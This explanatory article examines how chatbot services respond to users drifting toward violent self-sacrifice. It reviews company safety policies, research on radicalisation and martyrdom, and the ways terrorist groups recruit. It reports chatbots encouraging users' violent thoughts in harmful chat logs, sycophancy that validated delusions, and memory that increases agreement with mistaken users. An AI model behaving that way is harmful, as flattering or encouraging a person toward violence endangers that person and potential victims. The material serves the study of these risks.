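# How conversational AI should respond to users on a path toward violent self-sacrifice

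## What is violent self-sacrifice, and where does a chatbot come into it?

In violent self-sacrifice, a person tries to harm others for a cause or mission and expects or intends to die in the act. Suicide bombing is the best-known form, but the term also covers a gunman who attacks a crowd for a political or religious end and counts on the police to shoot him. Martyrdom is a broader term for any death that the person or their group regards as a worthy sacrifice for a belief, whether or not it harms anyone else. Kristinsdottir, Ebner and Whitehouse (2025), in *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities*, use "violent self-sacrifice" for what can follow when someone shares an extreme belief with a like-minded community and comes to feel at one with that community. They stress that most people who hold such beliefs never become violent.

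Chatbots are relevant because people confide in them. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google). More than a hundred services offer companion chatbots, such as Replika and Nomi, which play the part of a friend or partner. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, points out that these conversations, unlike those in a forum or group chat, are private and have no third person present to disagree. The man who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II had a long-running relationship with a Replika "girlfriend". The practical question is what the chatbot, and the company behind it, should do in a conversation like that.

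### Neighbouring acts

An act meets the definition if the person intends to harm others, expects to die, and acts for a cause. Each of the acts below fails at least one of these tests.

| Act | Example | Intent to harm others? | Expects or intends to die? | For a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide without harm to others | A man deep in debt ends his life alone | No | Yes | No |
| Protest suicide | The monk Thich Quang Duc set himself on fire in Saigon in 1963 over the treatment of Buddhists | No | Yes | Yes |
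| High-risk combat | A soldier volunteers to hold a bridge while the others withdraw | Yes | Accepts the risk, hopes to live | Yes |
| Murder-suicide in a family | A father kills his children and himself after a separation | Yes | Yes | No, the motive is private |
| Attack the attacker hopes to survive | Timothy McVeigh bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 and drove away | Yes | No | Yes |

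The boundaries of the definition are unclear. It doesn't depend on whether a state gave the order, so it includes a soldier who agrees to a mission with no way back, and the Japanese pilots who flew their aircraft into ships in 1944 and 1945. A father who kills his family to save them from what he believes is the end of the world may well think of that as a mission. Some attackers have probably not decided whether they want to live.

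A chatbot talks to people before any act, when the answers in the table may not exist yet. Someone who writes that his death ought to mean something could come to fit any of these rows, but it is far more likely that he will fit none of them.

### Self-harm rules and violence rules

The large companies write separate rules for self-harm and for violence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, has one rule against encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania, another against helping with illicit acts, including violent ones, and a third against content that supports violent extremism. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans the promotion of violent extremism under one heading and the promotion of suicide under another, which also covers eating disorders and bullying. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* divide the topics slightly differently. They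 group suicide instructions with guides to building weapons, as "dangerous activities", and put calls to kill people under harassment and incitement.

Within a conversation, the two treatments are more similar than the headings suggest. OpenAI's sample reply to a user who may kill himself acknowledges the feeling and gives crisis numbers, and a reply that changes the subject counts as a violation. Its sample reply to "I want to shoot someone" suggests talking to a trusted person or a professional, and OpenAI grades a bare refusal as flawed. If a user is vulnerable to radicalization (coming to hold extreme beliefs and, in some cases, to support or use violence for them), the model should de-escalate and discourage the user without lecturing. A model following all of this guidance could refuse to help with an attack and keep talking with the user.

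OpenAI's treatment of threats to others and of self-harm differs mainly in what happens after the chatbot replies. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described two routes. If a user seems to be planning to harm others, a small team reads the conversation, may ban the account, and may go to the police if the threat is imminent. A user at risk of self-harm gets empathy and a helpline, and OpenAI was at that time not referring such cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. By the following spring, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described a "zero-tolerance policy" on using its tools to assist violence. The company aimed to cut off offenders at once, though it also had mental-health experts helping with difficult cases. The Model Spec says that in mental-health discussions the model "should never change or quit the conversation", but a ban ends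 the conversation. Someone who tells ChatGPT that he means to die while killing others therefore falls under both the policy on violence and the policy on self-harm, which call for conflicting responses.

Anthropic's published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts has a similar gap. It covers detection, an on-screen banner and helplines, but contains nothing about suicidal users who also talk of harming other people.

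One such user appears in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own or their families' account. This user came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, concluded that the company's employees had to die, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

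In the logs, chatbots often acknowledged the feelings of users who disclosed suicidal thoughts, and encouraged self-harm in only a small number of cases. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them a third of the time. The researchers looked for people who had come to harm, so this rate can't be generalized to all chatbots, and with only 19 people, a few could have strongly affected it. Still, the difference is what one would expect if companies had worked more on conversations about suicide than on those about violence.

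### The parts of a chatbot service

A trained model writes the reply, but other parts of a commercial service can also act on the conversation, using different information.

The model gets its habits from training. In a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic describes rewarding its models for appropriate answers, which it defines partly from people's feedback and partly from its own idea of Claude's character. When it replies, the model has the text of the current conversation and whatever the service adds to it. It can refuse, argue, comfort, ask a question or suggest a helpline. It normally can't phone anyone, and OpenAI considers it overstepping for the model to tell a frightened user that it is contacting the police. When a chat grows too long to process, OpenAI gives the model only part of it, favouring the newest and most relevant messages, and the user may not know. OpenAI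 has also acknowledged that the effects of safety training can weaken in long exchanges, so a model that first suggested a hotline might give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later.

The next influence on the model is the written instructions it receives along with the user's messages. Some come from the company that made the model. Others come from an operator, a business that builds a product with the model (OpenAI calls it a "developer"). A companion app might use them to give the chatbot a name and a personality. Operators usually write these instructions in advance for all users, so they contain nothing about the particular person. OpenAI's ranking of instructions determines what operators can change. Its fixed rules come first, then its other instructions, then the operator's, then the user's. The rules on self-harm, violence and extremism have the top rank, so no operator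 can override them. The guidance on being warm and supportive in mental-health discussions ranks much lower, and an operator can override it.

Classifiers are automated systems, often smaller models, that scan conversations and label them. Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction on the theme, and triggers a banner with helplines. OpenAI's detection systems look for signs of planned violence, among other things, and pass what they find to staff. Other classifiers block a reply before it reaches the user. Classifiers are the only part of the service that can check every conversation, but they make mistakes. OpenAI has said that harmful replies got through because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was. A user with both suicidal and violent thoughts may be shown a helpline or investigated, depending on which classifier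 reacts.

Human reviewers have more context than the automated systems that flag conversations, and fewer cases to consider. At OpenAI, they read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismiss the case, act on it or escalate it for closer review. They are best placed to notice that a threat and a farewell are connected, but they come in late and see only the conversations an automated system has flagged.

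Finally, companies can act against the user's account. Anthropic may warn a user, slow or limit access, or suspend or end the account. Under Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, repeated violations can also lose a user access to other Google services. OpenAI also searches for other accounts belonging to a person it has banned. These measures are blunt and heavily used. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for violations of every kind, and reversed 42,000 of those bans after 398,000 appeals. Few of the bans can have involved a careful assessment of the user's state of mind. A ban denies the person one tool, but they can still act without it, and the chatbot loses whatever influence it had on them. Dukić and colleagues ask companies to build some route to help that goes beyond refusing and blocking.

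### Sycophancy and memory

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users to please them. OpenAI withdrew a version of its GPT-4o model because it was so agreeable that it validated harmful beliefs. The harm from sycophancy is usually minor, such as praise for a bad essay. But when someone is trying to work out whether God, the nation or history requires his death, agreement is about the worst response a chatbot can give. Even without mentioning violence, it can do damage by confirming his belief that he has been chosen.

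Models often have difficulty changing course once a conversation has gone that way. Anthropic had newer models continue real conversations that an older model had begun. When users were struggling with suicidal thoughts or other distress, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time. In a second set of conversations, which tested for sycophancy, it corrected course 10% of the time. The two results are not comparable because Anthropic did not select the second set for bad replies, so some of those conversations may not have needed correction. Anthropic attributes the low score to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, corrected course 37% of the time, but testers sometimes found its pushback excessive.

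That trade-off is sharper for companion chatbots, whose makers sell warmth. But the line between companion and general-purpose chatbots is fading. Dukić and colleagues note that general-purpose chatbots now have adjustable personalities and persistent memory, and that many people treat them as companions whatever the maker intended. For safety, how a person uses a chatbot probably matters more than how the company labels it.

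Memory can make sycophancy worse. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) had one model play a user with a mistaken belief and another play the assistant. They used one of three commercial memory products to condense the conversation into short notes, then gave a model those notes and a question on the same matter. They measured how often the model abandoned an answer it had got right without any notes and adopted the user's wrong one. On moral questions with a widely agreed answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so 5.7% of the time when it had the full earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had notes from a product called Mem0. All five models tested got worse with memory.

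The likely reason is that the notes keep the user's claims but lose the assistant's replies. With Mem0, the rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the mistaken belief and 42.1% when it had criticised it, but only 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. Another product, Zep, retained more of the criticism, and the assistant's pushback cut the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. These were invented conversations about ordinary moral lapses, and the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude may behave differently. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), an earlier study, found that stored user profiles were associated with more agreement in Claude Sonnet 4, GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro but made no significant difference to GPT 5.1. If the effect does carry over, a user who is talking himself into a mission could return the next day to a chatbot that has a record of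 the mission but not of its own objections.

Companies can also use memory for safety. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of suicide risk or of intent to harm others. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when a serious concern comes up, so that it can interpret a harmless-looking question in light of a threat the user made days earlier. In OpenAI's own tests spanning several conversations, safe replies rose by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so it is hard to know how often the model still fails. It also scored the two kinds of case separately and gave no figure for users who show signs of both.

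### A grievance, a wish to die, a plan

A person on this path may bring a chatbot any of three things, in any order, and the right reply may differ for each.

The first example is a user with a grievance, a man who writes that soldiers killed his cousin and nobody around him cares. A chatbot has no reason to refuse this conversation. The man may be right about the facts, and the chatbot can listen, talk about what happened, and disagree if he starts to blame a whole people. Treating him as a suspect would nearly always be a mistake, because most people with a grievance have no extreme beliefs, and most people with extreme beliefs never act on them.

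A user who wants to die needs care and support from other people, whatever reason he gives. But he may not see the death he wants as suicide, and may take the offer of a suicide hotline as proof that the chatbot has not understood him.

Once a user has a plan, the safety of strangers is also at stake. OpenAI tells its models to refuse help once a user has shown illicit intent, even with information they would give to anyone else. Dukić and colleagues call the extreme case "consultation at the point of intent", when someone looks for reassurance or justification before acting. The user may then mistake sympathetic listening, which was suitable when they were describing a grievance, for approval of the plan.

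People do not say which of the three applies to them. A user who says "I want to shoot someone" gives no reason or plan and does not say whether they expect to live. OpenAI's sample reply to this statement is kind but asks no questions. In the same rule, OpenAI forbids the model to ask about intent to decide whether to refuse, which protects ordinary users from interrogation, but it does not forbid asking to find out what is wrong.

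## Why do some people become willing to kill and die for a cause?

Many people have lost a job or a country, or had a cousin killed by soldiers, but almost none of them go on to kill anyone over it. Psychologists have three main explanations for why a few do. Significance quest theory focuses on a need to matter, identity fusion theory on a bond with a group, and the devoted actor account on values that a person will not trade away. These explanations are only partly rivals. The same researchers worked on several of the studies, and much of the debate is about which factor matters most.

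### The need to matter

Attackers and the people who knew them give many reasons for the attacks, including revenge, honour, money for the family, a place in heaven and devotion to a leader. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues think these reasons share an underlying motive, the wish to matter in the eyes of one's own group. *Divergent paths to martyrdom and significance among suicide attackers* (Webber, Klein et al., 2015) sets out a version of this theory in which humiliation is the most obvious trigger. The humiliation need not involve the enemy. Some Palestinian volunteers came forward after an affair, a divorce, infertility or an HIV diagnosis had shamed them in their own community, and dying for the cause offered a way to erase the shame. The threat of losing standing can also motivate people. Japanese kamikaze pilots did not much want to die and expected no reward afterwards,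 but refusing would have dishonoured them and their families. Other attackers have suffered no loss and have good prospects, but see a chance to become heroes.

A need to matter could just as easily lead someone into nursing or politics. According to the theory, it leads to violence when the person also finds a narrative in which killing for the group earns honour, and a network of people he trusts who treat that narrative as true. Researchers call this the 3N model, for need, narrative and network. It predicts that the person most at risk feels insignificant, or wants to be great, and spends his time among people who admire attackers. Removing any one of the three elements should weaken the will to act, and finding him another way to matter is probably the gentlest option.

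Experiments give this some support. In *The Psychology of Martyrdom*, a 2013 dissertation, Jocelyn Bélanger found that people became more willing to sacrifice themselves when their sense of personal worth fell, and more willing to do so to harm others when that loss was combined with a hostile ideology. *The Quest for Significance Motivates Self-Sacrifice* (Dugas, Bélanger and colleagues, 2016) reported six studies whose results are consistent with these findings.

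The theory is harder to test on people who have carried out suicide attacks. Webber and colleagues started from a database of 786 attackers outside Iraq and Afghanistan, searched news reports and militant websites for details of their lives and motives, and found enough on 219. In 149 of these cases, about two thirds, the reports mentioned a loss, a hoped-for gain or both. This is limited support for the theory, because a dead parent, divorced parents or unemployment each counted as a loss, and all of these also happen to people who attack no one. By far the most common sign of gain, found in 94 cases, was that the attacker wanted to be a martyr or to fight in a holy war, which is close to what the theory is meant to explain. The researchers had no comparison group, and they accept that this method alone can't properly test the theory.

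Attackers with more signs of the motive also killed more people, a result that is harder to explain away. The correlation was 0.47 after allowing for education, and the link came from signs of gain, not of loss. The amount of information on an attacker had no relation to the death toll, which counts against the explanation that deadlier attacks attract more reporting. The keenest volunteers may try hardest, or organizations may save them for the biggest targets. Women in the sample had thirteen times the odds of men of having lost a close relative, though with only 29 women the true figure could be much lower or higher.

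*The psychology of martyrdom* (Bélanger, Caouette and colleagues, 2014) presents a Self-Sacrifice Scale for measuring the motive in living people. Respondents rate how far they agree with ten statements about, for example, being ready to give their lives for a cherished cause. The scale was tested in eight studies with more than 2,900 participants, including jailed members of the Tamil Tigers, the Sri Lankan separatists who made heavy use of suicide bombing. According to HuffPost UK's *The Psychology of Terrorist Martyrdom*, high scorers were willing to swallow more teaspoons of Tabasco sauce when each one earned money for a charity they supported, and were more likely to "kill" themselves in a video game. Scores were unrelated to depression or suicidal thoughts, though whether real attackers are suicidal is a separate dispute.

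The scale measures devotion to any cause. In *Ambition and extreme behavior*, a 2023 study that used a shortened version, respondents named a cause that mattered to them and then said what they would give up for it. A human rights lawyer or a mountain rescuer could score near the top. In *Radicalization Leading to Violence*, a test of the 3N model, average scores on the full scale were 3.5 out of 7 in one sample and 2.6 in another, so it is quite ordinary for people to report a fair amount of readiness to die for something. The HuffPost UK piece ends by proposing that schools and mosques ask people similar questions to spot future martyrs, but this would mostly have identified people with strong convictions.

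### Oneness with a group

William Swann, Ángel Gómez and their colleagues begin their explanation with identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group, person or value so strong that harm to it feels like harm to oneself. In one common measure, respondents drag a small circle labelled "me" towards a large circle representing the group, and the overlap is their score. Fused people keep a strong sense of themselves as individuals and feel personally responsible for what happens to the group, whereas in ordinary identification people come to see themselves mainly as one member among many.

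The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse has tried to explain where fusion comes from, and his answer is mostly shared suffering. Whitehouse, Jong and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences*, gave the idea an evolutionary rationale. In their model, a group's chance of survival is proportional to

hE + (1 − h)P

where E is 1 if the group has had good fortune and 0 if it has met with disaster, P (from 0 to 1) is how well it does in its present struggle, and h is how much past fortune matters. Suppose h is 0.5, and extra effort by the members raises P from 0.2 to 0.4. The value for a fortunate group goes from 0.6 to 0.7. For an unlucky group it doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. Effort makes more difference after a disaster, so natural selection should favour people who give more to a group they have suffered with, and in the model the effect is strongest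 when the struggle is against another group.

Data from living people support this explanation, but weakly. In eight studies with 2,836 participants, including Vietnam veterans, martial artists and twins, Whitehouse and colleagues found that shared painful experience was associated with fusion, and fusion with a stated willingness to fight and die. Among 725 fans of English Premier League football, supporters of losing clubs were more willing to sacrifice themselves for a fellow fan in an imaginary dilemma than supporters of winning clubs were, but the correlation was 0.12, which leaves nearly all the variation unexplained.

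Someone can be fused with a family or a football club for life and never hurt anyone. Kristinsdottir and colleagues expect violence when fusion combines with three other things: a belief that an enemy threatens the group's existence, a view of that enemy as evil or less than human, and group norms that approve of violence. An intervention could target any of the three. A fused man who comes to see that his group will survive, or that its enemies are human, should be less likely to act, even if he loves the group as much as before. Attacking the group should make violence more likely, because he would see the attack as another threat.

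Newer evidence suggests that identity fusion can fade, although early theorists thought it was close to irrevocable. *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues, 2025) draws on surveys of 22,826 people in Spain between 2017 and 2022. On a scale from 0 to 6, average fusion with the country rose from 2.31 in 2019 to 2.72 in the first year of the pandemic, then fell to 2.21 by 2022. In Ukraine, average fusion rose when Russia's full-scale invasion began and had fallen eight months later, although the war had not ended. The rise in Spain was small, and the surveys in both countries sampled different people each time, so the averages can't show whether any strongly fused individual changed. If fusion needs an ordeal to sustain it, delay alone may help someone who is close to acting, unless he keeps renewing the ordeal by watching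 footage of it.

### Values that are not for sale

According to legend, the Persian king offered Leonidas of Sparta the rule of all Greece in 480 BCE if he would change sides, but Leonidas chose to die at Thermopylae. The anthropologist Scott Atran uses the story to introduce "devoted actors", people who combine fusion with a sacred value, which they refuse to trade for money or any other material gain. In *What Sustains Wars*, Atran (2025) argues that such people fight on against hopeless odds because they don't weigh what they stand to lose in the usual way, and so armies and governments keep misjudging them. American officials admitted that they had overrated the Afghan army and underrated Ukraine's.

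On this account, the people who act will be those who share a sacred value with comrades they feel one with and who see that value under attack. Threats of punishment and offers of reward are unlikely to stop them. Offers may even backfire, because people tend to react with outrage when asked to trade away a sacred value. Someone who shares the value has a better chance of stopping them by arguing that it calls for something other than killing. Some religious leaders have talked would-be suicide bombers out of attacks this way, without challenging their core beliefs.

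Atran's historical cases illustrate the idea, but he knows how each of them turned out, and a soldier defending his city is very different from a man who bombs a market. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, studied men closer to the people at issue. They spent two years among Pakistani immigrants in Barcelona and recruited 30 men who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. For each man, they picked six values that he would not give up for any material reward and that social pressure did not shift, and six that he held less firmly. One of the values was that nobody should ever caricature the Prophet Muhammad. Inside a brain scanner, the men rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to fight and die for each value.

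The average rating for sacred values was 6.59. While giving these ratings, the men showed less activity in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex than they did for ordinary values. Earlier research had linked those regions to weighing costs and consequences. This fits Atran's idea that the men weren't calculating, but doesn't prove it, because those regions have many functions and a man who made up his mind long ago may not need to deliberate.

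The researchers then showed each man his own rating next to an invented figure, which they said was the average rating in Barcelona's Pakistani community. Sometimes the figure matched his rating, and sometimes it was two points lower. After the scan he rated the values again. Men who moved their ratings of sacred values further toward the lower figure had shown more activity in one of the same frontal regions when they saw it. Hamid and colleagues conclude that people may become more flexible about how they defend a sacred value without giving up the value itself. This resembles disengagement, in which someone abandons violence but may keep the beliefs.

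The finding is encouraging but slight. The first ratings were so near the top of the scale that they could hardly move except down, and the men gave their second ratings immediately after the scan, so the change may not have lasted. The method also relied on a lie, which would hardly be acceptable from a counsellor or a chatbot. An honest version would need peers who actually object to violence.

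### Comparing the accounts

*Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice* (Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2021) compared how well fusion, sacred values and moral conviction predict extreme sacrifice by measuring all three in the same people. In six online studies, participants reported how fused they felt with their position on gun rights or abortion, whether they would give it up for money or some other benefit, and how closely it was tied to their sense of right and wrong. They then rated statements about fighting or dying for that position. The coefficients below show how many points willingness rose, on a seven-point scale, for each extra point on one predictor, with the other two held constant.

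| Participants | Issue | Fusion | Other significant predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 291 Americans | Guns | 0.18 | Sacred values, 0.08 |
| 108 Americans | Guns | 0.37 | None |
| 113 Americans | Guns | 0.14 (borderline) | None |
| 275 Americans | Abortion | 0.29 | None |
| 288 Americans | Abortion | 0.35 | Moral conviction, 0.24 |
| 197 Spaniards | Abortion | 0.24 | None |

Fusion was the strongest predictor every time, but the three measures together explained only 12% to 28% of the differences in willingness. The comparison may also have favoured fusion. Its items sound heroic ("I am strong because of my position on gun control"), and so do the statements about fighting and dying, so anyone who likes to agree with dramatic sentences will score high on both. The sacred-value items are less dramatic. Martel and colleagues acknowledge that their fusion scale may be the better instrument, and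 that sacred values may matter more in a conflict between groups, which they did not set up. The results are therefore weaker evidence against the devoted actor account than they seem.

In the Spanish study, a week or more after the first questionnaire, some participants were falsely told that a panel of psychologists had judged them to be wrong about their own character on four traits out of five. Among these people, the link between fusion and willingness to fight and die was about three times as strong as among those who got no feedback (0.43 against 0.14). Martel and colleagues connect this to the significance quest, since a blow to a fused person's self-image seems to push him towards the cause. Three attempts to do something similar by having people reflect on who they were, or on the legacy they hoped to leave, had no effect. The feedback result suggests that anyone arguing with a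 believer, including a chatbot, should avoid belittling him.

In *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members*, Gómez, Atran and colleagues (2022) examined the same ideas using data from 277 men in 35 Spanish prisons. Fifty-seven were jihadists, some involved in the Madrid bombings of 2004 or the Barcelona attack of 2017, and 79 belonged to Latino gangs such as the Latin Kings. The rest were either Muslims with no link to terrorism or members of local criminal bands. The researchers asked the Muslim prisoners about religion as their central value and the others about honour, choosing these values based on earlier interviews.

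The jihadists were willing to give up more for religion than any other set of prisoners was for its own value, and they were the only prisoners willing to give up more for their value than for their group. Since the other Muslim prisoners were also asked about religion, the difference can't be due to religion alone. The jihadists also said their bonds hadn't changed since sentencing, while gang members said theirs had weakened. The jihadists' answers seem to conflict with the Spanish and Ukrainian surveys, in which fusion faded. But the prisoners were relying on memory, and men who see their imprisonment as an injustice may feel that the ordeal has never stopped.

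Prisoners who thought their sentence was meant to humiliate or harm them felt more fused with their value and were willing to sacrifice more for it. Those who felt some tie to Spain, its police or the prison staff were willing to sacrifice less. Prisoners closer to their families tended to feel less discriminated against, which in turn was linked to a weaker sense of injustice. Gómez and colleagues infer that fair treatment and family contact could make prisoners less willing to sacrifice without changing their faith. They may well be right, but they questioned each prisoner only once, and prisoners who were already becoming less committed might have come to think better of their families and guards as a result.

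### Questionnaires and acts

The prison study shows how hard this research is. In a trial run, some inmates, especially jihadists, became uneasy when asked about dying and killing, so the researchers dropped the question and instead asked what prisoners would give up in jail, such as their prison income or contact with their families. Jihadists also took offence at offers to trade their religious values for money, so the team replaced the standard test of a sacred value with a measure of fusion. The researchers therefore asked real terrorists the mildest questions. Studies with direct questions about dying relied mostly on people with opinions about gun control and abortion.

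Stated willingness has some connection with behaviour. Martel and colleagues cite fieldwork from the 2011 Libyan uprising, where militiamen who felt more fused with their battalion were more likely to have volunteered for the front line than for supply and support. Gómez and colleagues report that the frontline fighters in Iraq who said they would sacrifice most had also suffered the heaviest casualties. But these men were already at war alongside comrades, unlike a civilian who has to decide alone whether to start killing.

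Among civilians, talk of this kind is far more common than violence. Hamid and colleagues surveyed 146 men to find candidates for the scanner, and 51 said they would be willing to fight and die for jihad on their own. The researchers had sought out radical opinions, so this isn't the rate in an ordinary community. Even so, no city has close to that proportion of attackers among the men who talk this way. The three accounts describe conditions that make violent self-sacrifice more likely, but they can't be used to identify who will commit it.

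### How organizations recruit

Until fairly recently, most people who carried out suicide attacks had an organization behind them. *Causes & Explanations of Suicide Terrorism*, a systematic review, cites a count of more than 40 groups that used the method between 1982 and 2013. The method attracts groups because it kills so many people. Webber and colleagues quote figures showing that suicide attacks made up 4% of terrorist attacks but caused 32% of the deaths.

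Recruiters look for a loss they can use, such as a private disgrace. They may also create a sense of loss by showing a comfortable young man in one country what is happening to Muslims in another and telling him that the humiliation is his too. Money seems to be a minor part of the offer, as Webber and colleagues found signs of payment in only seven of their 219 cases. Belonging probably matters more. Webber and colleagues cite research that found suicide terrorists more dependent, more eager for close relationships and easier for an authority figure to sway than other terrorists and the organizers of attacks. Many groups talk of brothers and sisters, which Whitehouse and colleagues see as a deliberate appeal to instincts that evolved for protecting kin. Hardship in training would strengthen the bond further. Friends can also persuade one another without a recruiter.

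Secrecy then keeps the volunteer from discussing the mission with a parent or wife who might beg him not to go. This cuts him off from the ties that were associated with a weaker sense of grievance in the Spanish prisons. It is hard to establish how far groups isolate recruits on purpose, because keeping a plot quiet would isolate them in much the same way.

Finally, the group makes it hard to back out. Palestinian organizations filmed volunteers reading a farewell statement, after which comrades might call the volunteer a "living martyr". The leader of the Tamil Tigers used to dine with attackers the night before their missions. Significance quest theory explains well why such rituals work. A man who joined to gain honour would now lose all of it by changing his mind, which puts him in roughly the position of the kamikaze pilot who had no wish to die. He may go through with the attack mainly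 because he can't face the people who are expecting it.

### People who recruit themselves

By 2018 the pattern had changed enough that *What do we know about suicide bombing?* (Ward, 2018) treated "self-starter" cells, which took their ideas from al-Qaeda or the Islamic State, as a separate development. Other attackers have no cell and put together a cause from what they read online, which may be a mixture that no organization would recognize. Kristinsdottir and colleagues report that lone terrorists resemble school and workplace shooters in personality, grievances and the path they follow, and differ considerably from terrorists who act in groups. Findings about Hamas or the Tamil Tigers may therefore not apply to lone attackers.

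Lone attackers still seem to have a group in mind. Kristinsdottir and colleagues describe computer analyses which found that attackers' manifestos contained more language of fusion than texts by non-violent extremists, along with more talk of existential threat, demonizing of the enemy and approval of violence. This is the best evidence for the fusion-plus-threat model among people who act alone, though it covers only attackers who wrote something, and manifestos are written to affect an audience. If fusion comes from shared ordeals, it is unclear how these attackers fuse with people they have never met. A belief in common ancestry can also produce fusion, which may explain some cases, particularly among white supremacists. Online communities may also contribute by giving members a shared story of suffering to relive together.

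People who act without a recruiter usually brood for a long time first. In a review of 377 targeted attacks that Kristinsdottir and colleagues cite, fixation on a person or cause preceded 81% of them. The review covered only cases that ended in an attack, and a great many people are fixated on something and harm no one. But a long build-up gives the person time to talk to someone. Unless he has announced a plan to an online audience, nobody is waiting for him to carry it out, so he can drop it with less shame than a volunteer who has recorded a farewell. He also has no commander or comrades to keep him convinced. Under the 3N model, he still needs somebody to tell him that his narrative is true. A forum can do that, and presumably so can a chatbot that agrees with him, though none of these studies looked at chatbots.

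## Are people who seek martyrdom suicidal?

In the theories described so far, people accept death for the sake of honour, a group or a value. But some attackers may have wanted to die anyway, and the cause may have given them a reason they could be proud of. If many attackers are like that, suicide prevention could also prevent attacks. If few are, asking about depression will miss most of them, and a man who thinks of himself as a soldier may be insulted by being given a suicide hotline number.

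Peterson and Densley (2026), in *Trends and Recommendations*, advise threat assessment teams to make suicide prevention part of their work, because American mass public shootings "often resemble suicide crises" with violence against others added. Experts on suicide bombing at first attributed it to mental disturbance, but for years afterwards most scholars thought the bombers were psychologically normal.

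### The case that bombers are ordinary

For *Dying to Win* (2005), the political scientist Robert Pape collected the suicide attacks he could find from 1980 to 2003. Nearly all belonged to organized campaigns, most of them meant to make a foreign army leave, and he reported no documented mental illness or earlier suicide attempts among the attackers. Atran had reached a similar view in *Genesis of Suicide Terrorism* (2003). He found that suicide attackers were about as educated and well off as their neighbours, with no unusual rate of mental disorder, and attributed their actions to the group and its beliefs.

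Organizations also decide whether suicide attacks happen. Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca (2016), in *Killing Without Dying*, point out that the Irish Republican Army never launched a suicide mission, even though it had members who were prepared to starve themselves to death. Having members willing to die is evidently not enough to lead an organization to use suicide attacks. Only a few of the 2,937 suicide bombers counted worldwide between 1981 and 2008 acted entirely on their own, according to Merari, Fighel and colleagues (2009), in *Making Palestinian “Martyrdom Operations”/“Suicide Attacks”*.

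This helps explain why campaigns occur, but it doesn't establish the volunteers' state of mind. A commander with sound strategic reasons for an attack could send a depressed nineteen-year-old. The sources were also news reports and militant obituaries, which would seldom mention that a martyr had been miserable for years, so the lack of documented mental illness is weak evidence that the attackers were well.

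### Merari's prisoners

Between 2002 and 2005, the Israeli psychologist Ariel Merari and his team tried to settle the question by interviewing and testing 15 Palestinians who had agreed or set out to carry out a suicide attack but were imprisoned instead. For comparison, they examined 14 organizers of such attacks and 12 men imprisoned for other political violence. A companion paper, *Personality Characteristics of “Self Martyrs”*, reports the psychological results.

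| Group | Number examined | Signs of depression | Suicidal tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be suicide bombers | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| Organizers | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Other violent prisoners | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The suicidal tendencies were not strong enough for a clinician to diagnose. Most of the would-be bombers also had what the psychologists called a dependent or avoidant personality, which made them easy for a leader or a crowd to influence.

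These groups are so small that even if the 15 were a fair sample of Palestinian bombers, the true share with suicidal tendencies could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. The team also relied partly on projective tests, in which a psychologist interprets what someone sees in an ambiguous picture or how he draws a house. Two psychologists can easily interpret the same drawing differently.

Critics also note that prison makes people depressed. The organizers and the other prisoners were in prison too, so prison can't explain the whole gap, though the would-be bombers had an extra reason for despair, having failed at something they had prepared to die for. Another doubt is that bombers who fail may differ from those who succeed. How much this matters depends on why they failed. An arrest on the way to the target reveals little about a bomber's mood. If they failed because they hesitated, one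 might expect the men who went through with it to have been more suicidal than those who failed.

The sociologists Robert Brym and Bader Araj interviewed relatives and friends of Palestinian bombers who had died, and heard of few signs of depression. This avoids the problems of studying imprisoned bombers whose attacks failed, but it introduces a worse one, because a family that honours a martyr has good reason to forget that he was unhappy, and may never have known. Merari's results remain the best direct evidence that a substantial minority of organized bombers had some wish to die, though 41 men from one conflict are a weak basis for generalizing.

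The same prisoners' accounts of their recruitment make the question harder to answer. Eight of the 15 had volunteered. One, whom Merari and colleagues call Samir, kept begging a militant he knew through work, who doubted he was serious. Recruiters had approached the other seven. Majed, an 18-year-old from a prosperous family, was arranging to study abroad when a Hamas commander asked him to carry out an attack. He disliked the idea but "did not know how to say no", and agreed in the hope of leaving the country first. Another man, Salah, told a commander that he did not want to die. He gave in after further meetings, an offer of money for his family and some time alone in a mosque.

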